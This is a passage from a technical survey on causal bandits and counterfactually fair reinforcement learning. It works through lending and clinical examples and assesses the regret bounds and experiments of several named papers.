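Setting all variables at once did fairly well without hidden confounders, but it never selected the best arm in the other simulations. In the simulation that matches the payroll example, the equations imply that setting Z alone succeeded 77% of the time and setting both variables at most 51%. Setting both therefore loses about a quarter of a payment per round for as long as the algorithm runs.

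Institutions cannot set every variable. A bank, for instance, cannot choose its borrowers' age or the unemployment rate. *On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits* (2025) and *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) define possibly optimal sets for cases where a learner can intervene on only some variables. All these methods rely on a correct graph. *Graph Learning Is Suboptimal in Causal Bandits* (2025) instead studies learners that do not know which variables directly affect the reward.

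### Interventions that depend on what the learner sees

The bank could also get everyone to pay on time by giving each borrower the due date they requested. This is a conditional intervention, written do(X = g(Z)), in which a rule g sets the variable X based on variables Z that the learner has already observed.

Simoes, Feigenbaum and colleagues (2025), in *The Minimal Search Space for Conditional Causal Bandits*, look for the variables worth controlling in this way. They assume that the learner knows the graph and can intervene on only one variable. They also assume that there are no hidden confounders, which excludes the payday example. In one of their examples, a doctor wants to improve a patient's kidney function over three weeks by treating weight, blood pressure or blood flow to the kidneys. Because of side effects, the patient can take medication in only one of the weeks. The doctor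 can use all measurements made up to that point.

A learner that could control several variables would only need to control the direct causes of the reward. If it can control only one, it may do better to choose an earlier variable that changes several direct causes together. Simoes and colleagues proved that a variable is worth considering if it is a direct cause of the reward, or if paths lead from it to two different direct causes and share no variable except the starting point. If all of a variable's influence passes through one later variable, the learner can do at least as well by controlling the later one.

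Their algorithm finds these variables by working backwards through the graph, in time proportional to the number of variables and arrows. In random graphs with 500 variables, it kept an average of 17% of the candidates when variables averaged two connections each, but 77% when they averaged 11. Published models of real systems tend to have few connections, and in some of the largest the algorithm kept less than 10% of the candidates.

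Simoes and colleagues then ran a bandit algorithm on four of the published models, 300 or 500 times each. It settled on good variables sooner when it started from the shorter list. Their theorem guarantees that the best variable is on the list, but they do not give a new regret bound. How quickly the learner finds that variable depends on the bandit algorithm.

### Interventions that change how a variable responds

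All the interventions so far replace a variable's usual causes. A soft intervention keeps the causes but changes their effect. Suppose the bank pays a bonus on regular deposits, and people start saving 35% of their salary instead of 30%. The savings equation becomes

X2 = 0.35·X1 + U2

Salary still affects the balance, and people still differ in thrift and luck.

*Causal Bandits with General Causal Models and Interventions* (Yan, Wei and colleagues, 2024) allows soft interventions of any strength on any number of variables at once, so there can be infinitely many arms. The learner knows the graph but not the equations. The noise terms must be independent of each other, added to the equations and unlikely to take extreme values. The equations must have bounded outputs and no sudden jumps.

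One version of their algorithm estimates each equation by least squares and keeps all the equations that fit the data reasonably well. It then chooses the intervention that would give the highest reward under the most favourable of these equations. If this prediction is too optimistic, the result of the trial helps to correct it.

The cumulative regret after T rounds is at most of the order of

K · d^(L−1) · √(T · dim(F) · log(N·T·cn(F)))

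Here d is the largest number of direct causes of any variable, L is the length of the longest causal path, and K measures how much a change can grow as it passes along a path. F is the class of possible equations. Its eluder dimension, dim(F), measures how many observations the learner needs before it can predict the results of new inputs. Its covering number, cn(F), is the number of equations needed to approximate the whole class.

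This total grows with √T, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. The number of possible interventions does not appear in the bound, and the number of variables, N, appears only in the logarithm. But an error in one equation affects the predictions for everything downstream, so the bound grows exponentially with L. For linear equations, the upper bound contains the factor d^L, while the lower bound on any algorithm's worst-case regret contains d^(L/2−1). With d = 3 and L = 4, these factors are 81 and 3, which leaves much uncertainty about how many trials a learner needs. The paper's main text contains proofs but no experiments.

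### Choosing for a population and choosing for oneself

All the experiments described here were simulations, with computer-generated rewards even when the graph came from a published model of a real system. They show that the algorithms work when the graph is correct, but not how often a bank or hospital would have a graph that accurate.

An institution needs less causal knowledge than a person who wants recourse. A bandit algorithm compares population averages, which it can measure by experiment. It would recommend the budgeting course under both Model A and Model B, because the average gain is the same. But an applicant with a score of 0.9 needs to know which model is true, since under Model B the course would lower their score.

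Recourse also has a different goal, which is to find the action that takes a person the least effort, and that person decides whether to act. A causal bandit is designed to find the highest average reward as the institution defines it. In the standard problem, the effort or harm that an intervention causes counts only if the reward includes it.

Failed trials also harm the people in them. In the example with 10 rare causes, Lattimore and colleagues' algorithm spends 500 of its 1,000 rounds on the rare settings and gives each of them 50 trials, even if one fails every time. Simple regret doesn't count those failures, but a bank that tested due dates this way would charge late fees to real borrowers.

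## What does fairness require of a bandit algorithm?

A lender can treat people unfairly while learning a fair policy, for example by trying its worst payment reminder only on members of one ethnic group. Fairness therefore has to cover the learning period as well as the final policy.

A bandit algorithm can also be unfair to people, whether they are the options it chooses among or the ones who receive those options. In lending, for example, it might choose which applicant gets a loan or which letter to send a borrower. When people receive the options, some may benefit less than others, and some get worse results because the algorithm tries uncertain options on them in order to learn.

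### When the options are people

Joseph, Kearns and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness in Learning*, imagine a lender that chooses each day between k applicants, one from each of k groups. An applicant's quality is their expected reward to the lender, μ. The algorithm may give applicant i a higher chance of the loan, π, than applicant j only if i is better:

πi > πj only if μi > μj

Meritocratic fairness requires that, with high probability, this condition holds for every pair in every round. A policy of always lending to the best applicant satisfies it, so a fully informed lender loses no reward by being fair. But a lender that is still learning must give two applicants equal chances until it has good evidence that one is better.

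Joseph and colleagues' algorithm keeps a confidence interval for each group's average reward. It gives two groups equal chances if their intervals overlap or if a chain of overlapping intervals connects them. Separating the groups can take a long time. If the repayment rates of k groups are evenly spaced between 0 and 1, neighbouring groups differ by about 1/k. Detecting a difference that small takes about k² loans to each group, or about k³ in total.

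Joseph and colleagues proved that with k groups, a fair algorithm may need on the order of k³ rounds before its average loss per round starts to fall, compared with k rounds for an ordinary algorithm. With 10 groups, that is 1,000 rounds instead of 10, ignoring constants. The delay can be far longer when quality depends on applicants' features. If people repay only when they meet every condition on an unknown list, the number of rounds can grow exponentially with the number of features. If quality is a linear function of the features, the growth is only polynomial, and *Fair Algorithms for Infinite and Contextual Bandits* (Joseph, Kearns and colleagues, 2016) improved the guarantees for that case.

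Meritocratic fairness protects good applicants from being passed over, but it takes their quality as given. If discrimination by employers makes members of one group less able to repay, the lender can keep refusing them.

### Who bears the cost of learning?

*Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining* (Baek and Farias, 2021) studies how the losses from trying uncertain options fall on different groups. Suppose a bank sends each group a different payment reminder, which gets 75% of group A and 85% of group B to pay on time. The bank has a new letter that works 70% of the time in both groups, but it does not know this yet. Each time the bank sends someone the new letter instead of their group's current reminder, it reduces on-time payments by 0.05 on average in group A and 0.15 in group B.

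It takes more trials to tell 70% from 75% than to tell 70% from 85%. Suppose group A would need 900 trials on its own and group B would need 100. Results from one group can also be used to learn about the other, so 900 trials are enough for both.

| Trials of the new letter | Payments lost in A | Payments lost in B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups learn separately: 900 in A, 100 in B | 45 | 15 | 60 |
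| All 900 in A | 45 | 0 | 45 |
| 850 in A, 50 in B | 42.5 | 7.5 | 50 |

Testing only on group A gives the lowest total regret, but group A then gains nothing from sharing data, while group B learns from the tests without taking part. Baek and Farias proved that, under broad conditions, every algorithm with the lowest possible long-run regret leaves some group with no benefit from sharing. These algorithms run trials on the people who lose least from them, here group A, because its alternative is worse.

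One proposed compromise is the Nash solution from bargaining theory, which maximises the sum of the logarithms of the groups' gains from sharing. If group B takes x of the trials, group A gains 0.05x and group B gains 0.15(100 − x). This sum is highest at x = 50, as in the last row. Both groups benefit, and the total loss is 5 payments higher than the minimum. In a case study on doses of the blood thinner warfarin, the Nash solution balanced the gains between patient groups and increased total regret slightly.

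Sharing data can even harm a group. *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which a minority's regret stays constant if LinUCB, a standard algorithm, serves it alone, but grows with √T over T rounds if the algorithm also serves a majority. In a slightly different case, the majority's presence helps the minority, and no algorithm can get the better result in both cases. Baek and Farias call the harmful case somewhat pathological, because it depends on a fixed time horizon and the harm disappears in the long run.

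Raghavan and colleagues also found that if users vary enough, an algorithm that always picks the option that currently looks best learns almost as well as any other, and the harm to the minority nearly vanishes. Nobody then has to receive an option that looks worse for the sake of later users. But a bank would have to check that its borrowers vary enough, and if they don't, avoiding experiments has drawbacks too. *Multi-disciplinary fairness considerations in machine learning for clinical trials* (2022) points out that exploration conflicts with a doctor's duty to give each patient the best treatment, but that refusing to explore can slow learning and cause unfairness through lack of information.

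### Equal results for different groups

Even without any experiments, an option may help some users more than others. *Achieving User-Side Fairness in Contextual Bandits* (Huang, Labille and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of Alice and Bob, two pupils with the same grades. Software recommends a video to each, and the reward, which represents how much the pupil learns, is 0.60 for Alice and 0.80 for Bob. Giving every video a fair share of recommendations would not help Alice. The paper instead requires the average rewards of two groups of users to differ by no more than a tolerance τ.

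The Fair-LinUCB algorithm builds on LinUCB, which estimates each option's reward with a linear model and adds a bonus for uncertainty. Fair-LinUCB adds a second bonus that is larger for options that favour the group whose average reward is currently lower. A constant γ scales this second bonus.

The test of Fair-LinUCB combined census records, which stood in for pupils, with data on YouTube videos. Pupils learned more from a speaker of their own gender, and 70 of the 100 videos had a female speaker. Under LinUCB, average rewards were 0.839 for female pupils and 0.802 for male pupils. Deleting gender and closely related features from the data barely reduced the gap. Fair-LinUCB with γ = 3 gave both groups an average reward of 0.819, and the average loss compared with the best video rose only from 0.050 to 0.052.

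The same setting did much worse when half the videos had a female speaker. It closed a gap of only 0.012 by reducing both groups' rewards, from 0.824 and 0.812 to 0.709. A smaller γ might have avoided some of this loss.

Sometimes equality requires a loss however well the algorithm is tuned. Suppose a bank has equal numbers of borrowers in two groups, and its letters lead to these rates of on-time payment:

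| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Letter 1 | 90% | 60% |
| Letter 2 | 70% | 70% |

Sending each group its better letter gives an average on-time payment rate of 80%. Group B cannot do better than 70%, so the best way to make the groups equal is to send everyone letter 2. This lowers the average to 70%, a loss of 10 on-time payments per 100 letters. If the bank tolerates a gap of τ, up to 0.2, the loss per letter is (0.2 − τ)/2, so tolerating a gap of 0.1 halves the loss. Making the groups equal this way hurts group A without helping group B, so the bank would do better to write a letter that works for group B.

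In this example, Fair-LinUCB would enforce equality only temporarily, because its fairness bonus shrinks as the estimates become more certain. Once the bonus is small enough, the algorithm will go back to sending letter 1 to group A. The shrinking bonus is also why Huang and colleagues could prove a regret bound almost as good as LinUCB's.

### A causal graph for recommendations

*Achieving Counterfactual Fairness for Causal Bandit* (Huang, Zhang and Wu, 2021) compares each user with a counterfactual version of the same user instead of comparing groups. In its causal graph, a user's features X influence both the recommended item A and the reward R. The item affects the reward directly and through intermediate variables, such as how relevant the user finds it.

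A policy π is a soft intervention on A, because it changes how the item depends on the user's features. The expected reward for a user with features x is

μπ = Σ Pπ(a | x) · E[R | do(a), x]

where the sum runs over the items a. A simple learner would estimate the reward separately for every combination of user and item features. The paper's first algorithm, D-UCB, uses the graph to reduce the number of estimates. It looks for a set of variables W that d-separates the reward from all other user and item features. This means that W blocks every path between them in the graph, so once W is known, the other features give no further information about the reward. Then

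E[R | do(a), x] = Σ E[R | w] · P(z | x, a)

where z stands for the intermediate variables in W, and the sum runs over their values. D-UCB assumes that P(z | x, a) is already known and that there are no hidden confounders, so it only has to learn the average reward for each combination w.

In the paper's email advertising example, the user and email features have 288 combinations, but W contains only the time of sending, the template and a measure of fit, which have 12. D-UCB adds a margin of √(2·log(1/δ)/N) to each of the 12 averages, where N is the number of observations and δ is the chance of error. It then picks the policy with the highest estimate. Its cumulative regret is at most of the order of √(|W|·T), ignoring logarithmic factors, where |W| is the number of combinations in W.

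### Allowing only fair choices

The second algorithm, F-UCB, adds a fairness condition. If s⁺ and s⁻ are the two values of the protected attribute, a policy is fair to a user with features x when

|E[R(π, s⁺) | x] − E[R(π, s⁻) | x]| ≤ τ

Counterfactual fairness for a classifier compares two decisions, whereas this condition compares two rewards under the same policy. A policy can therefore treat the user and their twin identically and still violate the condition. If group membership causes the differences in the table of letters, letter 1 fails the condition for any tolerance below 0.3, because it works much better for one twin than for the other.

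A bank with a causal model can calculate a classifier's decisions about a person and their twin before using the classifier, but it cannot calculate their rewards in advance because it does not yet know how people respond to its letters. F-UCB therefore has to estimate the difference between the two rewards during deployment, while treating each arriving user fairly. It adds a margin for error to each estimated difference, permits only policies whose total stays within τ, and picks the most promising one. If the protected attribute affects the user's other features, the data may not determine the difference, so the paper gives upper and lower bounds on each counterfactual reward.

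The regret bound for F-UCB is of the order of

√(|W|·T) / (τ − Δ0)

again leaving out logarithms. Δ0 is the largest difference in reward under a safe policy, one that is fair in every round. If the safe policy is close to the limit, the bound becomes very loose. With τ = 0.1, the exact bound contains a factor of 21 when Δ0 is zero and 201 when it is 0.09.

Huang and colleagues define this regret relative to the best policy, fair or unfair, but that definition cannot be right in general. In the example with two letters, every fair policy loses 0.1 per round compared with the best unfair one, so the loss grows in proportion to T, not √T. The bound makes sense only if regret is measured against the best fair policy.

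Chen, Tian and Quinn (2025), in *Causal Logistic Bandits with Counterfactual Fairness Constraints*, note that F-UCB assumes a safe policy exists but does not use it to choose actions. It is unclear how the algorithm could approve anything in early rounds, when its margins are wide. The published formula suggests that this problem lasts a long time. The margin for the difference is √(8·log(1/δ)/N), and the experiments set δ to 1/t² in round t. Even if all 5,000 rounds of an experiment had gone to the same combination, the final margin would be 0.165, which is too wide for a tolerance of 0.1.

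The experiments must therefore have used a smaller margin or some extra rule. The table shows results for email advertising, averaged over five runs of 5,000 rounds each. UCB is an ordinary bandit algorithm, and C-UCB is an earlier causal one that uses the reward's direct causes.

| Tolerance | Regret of F-UCB | Unfair choices: UCB | C-UCB | D-UCB | F-UCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 392 | 3,030 | 3,176 | 3,473 | 0 |
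| 0.3 | 355 | 482 | 594 | 739 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 314 | 18 | 27 | 47 | 0 |

D-UCB and F-UCB both had lower regret than the other two algorithms, which supports using the graph to reduce the number of estimates. The counts of unfair choices are much weaker evidence. According to the equations in the paper's appendix, changing a user's gender changes the expected reward by the same amount, less than 0.05, whichever email they get. Every email would then satisfy even the strictest tolerance, so the counts probably reflect errors or uncertainty in the estimated differences.

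In a second experiment, on video recommendations, Fair-LinUCB made 2,053 unfair choices out of 5,000 at a tolerance of 0.1, while F-UCB made none. Fair-LinUCB had lower regret, about 250 compared with 361 for F-UCB. But the reward in this experiment was a sum of separate effects of the user and the video, so no choice of video could have changed the difference in reward between twins.

Other papers require the learner to equalise different things. *Identifying Best Fair Intervention* (2021) applies a counterfactual condition to groups while searching for the best intervention. In *A Causal Decomposition Approach for Fair Contextual Multi-Armed Bandits*, Chen, Tian and Quinn separately measure the protected attribute's direct effect, its indirect effect through other features, and the association due to common causes. An employer could then set a strict limit on the direct effect and a looser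 one on the effect through qualifications. These definitions concern rewards within a single round, so they would need to change if a decision altered a person's later circumstances.

### Learning about rewards that nobody receives

Since a learner may not know any safe policy at the start, the algorithm in Chen and colleagues' 2025 paper allows some unfair choices but limits their total. It subtracts a penalty from the estimated reward of unfair options and raises the penalty whenever the estimated difference exceeds the tolerance. According to the paper's theorem, both the regret and the total violation grow more slowly than the number of rounds. A stricter setting can bring the total violation to zero, but rounds well within the limit offset rounds that exceed it, which does not help a borrower whom the bank treated unfairly in an early round.

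*Minimax Optimal Regret for Causal Logistic Bandits with Counterfactual Fairness* (Huh, Bae and Lee, 2026) identifies a more basic problem, which is that the learner never observes the counterfactual reward. If all of a bank's borrowers are women, it will not learn how men with the same records would have responded to its letters, however many it sends. The bank therefore cannot tell from its data whether a letter is fair.

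Huh and colleagues proved that in such cases any algorithm can be forced into a combined loss, from regret and unfairness, that grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Chen and colleagues had argued that errors about counterfactual rewards shrink as fast as errors about real ones, because both depend on the same kinds of features. Huh and colleagues' result shows that the options together must also produce data on everything that affects the counterfactual rewards.

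Even then, fairness makes learning slower. Huh and colleagues construct a problem with three options: one with a high reward that may be unfair, a safe one with a slightly lower reward, and one with a low reward that is the only source of information about whether the first is fair. If the learner spends m rounds gathering information, its remaining error is about √(V/m), where V measures how hard the rewards and differences are to estimate. Apart from constants and logarithms, the total loss is

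m + T·√(V/m)

The best choice of m is proportional to V^(1/3)·T^(2/3), and the total loss is of the same order. Huh and colleagues proved that no algorithm can guarantee a better rate in general. Over a million rounds, T^(2/3) is 10,000, while √T, the usual rate without a fairness condition, is 1,000. The total loss is relative to the best fair policy, so it is in addition to any reward the bank gives up by being fair.

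In simulations with 10,000 rounds, the two algorithms had smaller total violations than earlier methods, including Chen and colleagues'. Some earlier methods earned more reward than the best fair policy by choosing unfair options. The simulations used a much shorter trial period than the proof requires, so they are better evidence for the approach than for the guarantee.

Both algorithms choose options at random during the trial period, without checking whether the options are fair. People who arrive early therefore receive some unfair options so that later users can have fair ones. Random choice spreads the trials across groups in proportion to how often each group arrives, but a bad letter may still harm one group more than another.

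## How is fairness defined when decisions change people's later circumstances?

The fairness conditions for bandits apply to one round at a time. But a bank's decision this year can change a borrower's credit record, which can change the bank's decision next year. A bank that treats everyone alike in each round can therefore still widen the gap between two groups.

### From one decision to two

Madhavan, Maiti and colleagues (2021), in *Intervention Efficient Algorithm for Two-Stage Causal MDPs*, study the simplest extension of a causal bandit to causal reinforcement learning. Their example is a doctor who first suggests a lifestyle change or a mild medicine, then sees the patient again with new symptoms and chooses a final treatment. A causal bandit cannot represent this because the first choice affects the situation the doctor faces next.

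In their model, the learner starts in state 0, makes an intervention, moves to one of k other states, intervenes again and receives a reward of 0 or 1. Each state has its own causal graph. The learner finds the best policy π* by working backwards:

π*(i) = the intervention a with the highest E[Ri | a]

π*(0) = the intervention b with the highest Σ P(i | b) · E[Ri | π*(i)]

Here Ri is the reward from state i, P(i | b) is the probability that b leads to that state, and the sum runs over the k states. Suppose the best final treatment cures 90% of patients with mild symptoms and 50% of those with severe ones. If 60% of patients have mild symptoms after a lifestyle change and 75% do after the medicine, with the rest having severe symptoms, the overall cure rates are 74% and 80%, so the doctor should start with the medicine.

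The learner cannot choose to start in a second-stage state, so it learns little about states it rarely reaches. Madhavan and colleagues' algorithm uses a third of its rounds to estimate where the first interventions lead, a third to observe how the variables in each state behave, and a third to measure rewards. It solves an optimisation problem to set how often it uses each first intervention. Within a state, it saves trials in the same way as Lattimore and colleagues' algorithm.

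The simple regret after T rounds is at most of the order of

√(max(λ, m0/p) · log(NT) / T)

where N is the number of interventions in each state, m0 measures how many variables in the first state have rare values, and p is the smallest non-zero transition probability. The quantity λ measures how hard the rewards are to learn under the best exploration plan, and it can be much smaller than the number of combinations of state and intervention. However, the guarantee applies only after about N·m/p³ rounds, where m is the largest count of rare values in any state. With N = 21, m = 2 and p = 0.1, that is 42,000 patients, ignoring logarithms. A later paper, *Causal Contextual Bandits with Adaptive Context* (Madhavan, Maiti and colleagues, 2024), lets the variables within a state affect each other and allows some hidden confounders.

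An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm could find the same policy with enough trials, so the causal graph only saves time here. But fairness requires a causal model because trials alone, however many, can't show how the same borrower would have fared as a member of another group, or how much of a gap between groups comes from the bank's own decisions.

### A loan that widens a gap

Suppose that employers cut the jobs of group B first in a downturn. Everyone in group A starts with a credit score of 640 and everyone in group B with 620. The bank lends to anyone with at least 600, so in the first year everybody gets a loan. A year later the scores are

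Group A: new score = old score + 35 + U

Group B: new score = old score + 5 + U

where the noise term U follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 50. Without a loan, a person's score changes only by U.

The group averages are now 675 and 625, so equal approval has widened the gap from 20 points to 50. If the bank keeps its cut-off at 600 in the second year, it will lend to 93% of group A and 69% of group B.

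### The same person with the same past decisions

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Data Preprocessing*, extend counterfactual fairness to sequences of decisions. Let h be a person's history up to time t, including their protected attribute z and all their past states, actions and rewards. A policy is fair at time t if, for every action a and every other value z′ of the attribute,

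P(At(Z←z′) = a | h) = P(At(Z←z) = a | h)

At(Z←z′) is the action that the person's counterfactual twin, whose protected attribute Z is set to z′, would receive. The twin has the same noise terms and has received the same past actions as the person, but may have different states because the protected attribute affects those states.

The bank meets this condition in the first year, because it lends to every borrower and every twin, but not in the second. For example, a member of group B whose score has fallen to 580 was expected to score 625, so U is −45. The twin in group A also had a loan and the same bad luck, so the twin's score is 640 + 35 − 45 = 630. The bank refuses the borrower but would have approved the twin. About 24% of group B are in this position.

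The bank could comply by averaging the two scores and lending if the average is at least 600. It would then approve 84% of each group. But the condition limits only the bank's decisions, not their consequences. Each loan would still benefit group A more, so twins who receive both loans would be 80 points apart by the third year.

### Working out the twin's history

Wang and colleagues prove that a policy is fair in this sense if its only inputs are past actions and a list of the person's states and rewards under every value of the protected attribute. The borrower above and their twin have the same list (630 in group A, 580 in group B), so the policy cannot treat them differently. If the environment's rules stay the same over time, the best policy of this kind needs only the current list of states as input.

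The bank's files contain one entry from each list. The algorithm estimates the others before any policy learning begins:

1. Fit a model μ(s, a, z) that predicts the average next state and reward from the current state, the action and the protected attribute.
2. For the first state, subtract the average for the person's own group and add the average for the other group.
3. For each later state, subtract the prediction for the real person and add the prediction for the twin:

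   ŝt(z′) = st − μ(st−1, at−1, z) + μ(ŝt−1(z′), at−1, z′)

4. Treat rewards the same way, then average each reward over its versions, weighted by the size of the groups.
5. Give the result to any standard algorithm that learns policies from existing records.

For the borrower with 580 points, step 3 gives 580 − 625 + 675 = 630. The calculation runs forward in time because each estimate uses the twin's previous state. Once the policy is in use, the software has to store every person's list between decisions. It also has to use the person's protected attribute, which is again a legal problem for US lenders.

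The method assumes that no hidden confounder affects both an action and what follows it, though one often does in old loan files. It also assumes that the next state and reward depend only on the current state, the action and the protected attribute, and that the noise is additive, as U is here.

Under these conditions and some technical ones, Wang and colleagues bound both the lost reward and the remaining unfairness. The bound on lost reward has three parts, which come from errors in the estimated twins, fitting the policy to n records, and stopping the training early. The second part shrinks roughly as 1/√n. The first two contain the factor 1/(1 − γ)³, where γ is the discount applied to later rewards. At γ = 0.9, the value used in the experiments, the factor is 1,000, so the bound gives little assurance for a small dataset.

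### A test on calls to opioid patients

The method's main test used PowerED, a trial in which software chose weekly support for people at risk of harm from opioid painkillers. The options were a short automated call, a longer recorded call or a 20-minute call with a counsellor. Reported pain was one of the software's inputs. Hispanic Americans often report fewer pain conditions despite being more sensitive to pain, so software that doesn't use ethnicity as an input could still give them too few counsellor calls.

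Wang and colleagues trained policies on the records of 207 patients over 12 weeks. They measured unfairness as the share of decisions that would have been different for the patient's twin, separately for education, age, sex and ethnicity. Unfairness was 39% to 61% for a policy that used all the data, 8% to 21% for one that left out the protected attribute, and 6% to 16% for their method. Most of the improvement came from leaving out the attribute. In simulations, however, leaving it out worked less well as the attribute's influence on patients' states grew, while their method stayed fairer.

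The trial data provide little evidence of how much fairness reduces reward. Choosing calls at random earned a total reward of 56.5 to 56.7, the fair method 56.9 to 57.1, and the policy that used all available information 56.9 to 57.3. Because random choice did almost as well as the best policy, no fairness condition could reduce the reward much. *PyCFRL* (2025), a software library, lets other researchers apply the method and estimate a policy's reward and unfairness on their own data.

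### Matching ranks instead of differences

With additive noise, bad luck lowers the borrower's score and the twin's score by the same number of points. Suppose instead that scores in group B vary twice as much after a loan, with a standard deviation of 100. A score of 580 is then only 0.45 standard deviations below the group's average, which is not unusual. The additive method would still put the twin 45 points below the average of group A.

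*A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) matches quantiles instead. The borrower is at about the 33% quantile among members of group B with the same history, so the twin is at the same quantile of the corresponding distribution for group A. That is 0.45 × 50 = 22.5 points below 675, or 652.5.

This replaces additive noise with a weaker assumption that includes it as a special case, namely that each state variable and the reward always increases with a single noise term of its own. The proof also drops the earlier paper's fixed limit on errors in the estimated twins, which was doubtful because each estimate builds on the last and errors can accumulate. However, the proof requires separate data for estimating twins and for learning the policy, and the software has to fit many quantiles for every state variable. The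 assumption that people keep their rank still can't be tested with ordinary data. It fails if whatever helps people in one group harms them in the other, much as in Model B of the budgeting course.

In simulations without additive noise, the new method was fairer than every alternative except random choice. The 2025 method was less fair than the new one and produced less reward. The methods' results were closer on the PowerED data. The table shows the share of decisions that would have been different for the twin, averaged over 50 repetitions.

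| Policy | Education | Ethnicity | Sex | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses all the data | 45% | 46% | 66% | 35% |
| Leaves out the protected attribute | 17% | 17% | 6% | 13% |
| Additive noise (2025) | 14% | 18% | 7% | 10% |
| Matched quantiles (2026) | 11% | 10% | 9% | 10% |

Matching quantiles helped for education and ethnicity, made no difference for age and did slightly worse for sex. The comparison is biased towards the new method, because Zhang and colleagues calculated every policy's unfairness using that method's own estimates of the twins. The choice of estimate seems to matter a lot, since the additive method's unfairness for education was 6% in the 2025 paper and 14% here, on the same patients.

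### Ruling out some causal paths

Counterfactual fairness over time removes every influence of the protected attribute on decisions. *Learning Optimal Fair Policies* (Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser, 2018) allows some influences and forbids others. In its example, a hotline decides which reports of child abuse to follow up with a visit. Race should not affect that decision directly, but it might be acceptable for race to affect it through behaviour that actually predicts abuse. Policymakers, lawyers or the public have to decide which influences are acceptable.

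Let M stand for the variables on the permitted paths and S for the protected attribute. For each decision Ak, the forbidden paths must have no average effect:

E[Ak(s, M(s′))] − E[Ak(s′)] = 0

The first term changes the attribute from s′ to s but leaves M as it would have been under s′. A second condition of the same form applies to the final outcome, such as whether the child ends up in hospital.

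To learn a policy, Nabi and colleagues look for the probability distribution that is closest to the data among those with no forbidden effects, and optimise the policy for that distribution. Real people still come from the original, unfair distribution, so the policy averages over S and M instead of using each person's recorded values. This is strange when the variable is a permitted one, because a bank that allowed savings to count would have to ignore how much a particular applicant had saved.

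The paper's main theorem, which states that the forbidden effects remain zero under any policy and however the outcomes arise, cannot be true in general. In the lending example, with the starting score as the permitted variable, a loan adds 30 points less in group B at every starting score, so no change to the assumed distribution of groups or starting scores can remove that effect.

In a simulation with two decisions, the fairness conditions lowered the average outcome from 7.2 to 6.1, compared with 4.8 under the policy that generated the data. The researchers also used records of 5,278 criminal defendants, but with only one decision each, so this did not test fairness over time. In most settings, the fair policy narrowed the gap between the jailing rates of Black and white defendants. Part of the gap remained because the fairness conditions permitted the path through prior convictions.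 *Pragmatic Fairness* (2023) criticizes such methods for relying on an imagined change to the protected attribute, and instead examines what the available actions can do about unequal outcomes.

### Where does the gap come from?

Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *What Hides behind Unfairness?*, examine the environment as well as the decision-maker. An environment has fair dynamics if the protected attribute has no direct effect on the reward or the next state. To check this for the next state S′, an analyst compares members of the two groups who are in the same state and receive the same action:

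direct effect = Σ (E[S′ | A, s, a] − E[S′ | B, s, a]) · P(s, a | B)

where the sum runs over states s and actions a. In the lending example this is 655 − 625 = 30 points, so the dynamics are unfair. The other 20 points of the gap existed before the bank did anything, and its decisions in the first year added nothing, since they were the same for everybody.

A nonzero direct effect shows that the dynamics are unfair, but they can also be unfair when the effect is zero, because the effect is an average. For example, if loans favoured group A at high scores and group B at low ones, the average could be zero.

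Deng and colleagues tested the formula in a simulation where a city sends workers to deal with problems such as rat infestations in two communities. The estimated direct effects were close to zero when the environment was fair and grew as one group's advantage increased. They also built a learning algorithm, InsightFair, which treats groups differently only if the dynamics are unfair or one group starts behind. In an unfair environment, it greatly reduced the gap in long-term rewards while slightly lowering performance. A competing method that equalised the groups' states also reduced the gap, but by making the better-off group worse off.

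One argument is that unfair dynamics mathematically justify compensating the disadvantaged group. The mathematics shows that equal treatment may not produce equal results, but whether the bank should make up for what employers did is a moral question. Helping borrowers through recourse might be another way to narrow the gap.

Compensation can also conflict with counterfactual fairness. Suppose the bank gives members of group B a payment holiday worth 30 points, which stops the gap from growing. Their twins in group A would not get one, so the policy is counterfactually unfair. Offering the holiday to anyone who loses their job does not solve this, because some members of group B lose jobs that their twins would have kept.

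Definitions of long-term group parity depend only on results. *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (2025) proposes qualification gain parity, which requires people's qualifications to improve by the same expected amount, on average, in each group over time. If the credit score is the qualification, the average gains in the first year are 35 and 5 points, so the bank does not meet this requirement. It would meet it by refusing everyone, since the average gain would then be zero in both groups. Equal gains would also preserve the 20-point gap that existed at the start. Other measures avoid this by comparing where the groups end up.

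The next table applies each definition to the bank's two years of lending.

| Definition | First year, loans for all | Second year, cut-off of 600 |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual fairness over time | Met | Not met |
| Path-specific, effects of job losses forbidden | Met for decisions, not for scores | Not met |
| Path-specific, all effects through scores and jobs permitted | Met | Met |
| Fair dynamics | Not met, because of employers | Not met, because of employers |
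| Qualification gain parity | Not met | Not met |

*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that decisions can steer a population towards states where the decision-maker gives up less to be fair. If the bank offered payment holidays in the first year, fewer members of group B would fall below 600, and in the second year the bank would have to make fewer risky loans to approve both groups equally.

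### Does holding past decisions fixed hide discrimination?

Suppose a prejudiced loan officer had made the first year's decisions, lending to everyone in group A and refusing everyone in group B. The average scores would then be 675 in group A and 620 in group B. In the second year, the bank replaces the officer with counterfactually fair software.

Suppose a member of group B was refused a loan and now has a score of 620. The definition holds past actions fixed, so it assumes the twin was refused too and has a score of 640. But the officer would have lent to the twin, whose score would now be 675. The software therefore corrects for only 20 of the 55 points between them, leaving out the 35 points lost through the refusal.

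Wang and colleagues reply that past actions cannot be undone, and that fairness from now on is a separate task from repairing earlier decisions. The bank cannot undo its refusal, but it can still make up for the effects. Wang and colleagues also point out that if past actions could vary, the definition would depend on how the previous decision-maker behaved. That would make the definition harder to apply, but the refused borrower is complaining about that very behaviour.

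They offer a stricter definition, which requires the next action to be the same whatever the past actions and the value of the protected attribute. This is too strict, because a patient who spoke to a counsellor last week would have to get the same call this week as if they had not, even if the conversation had solved the problem. The definition also lowers the reward the best policy can achieve.

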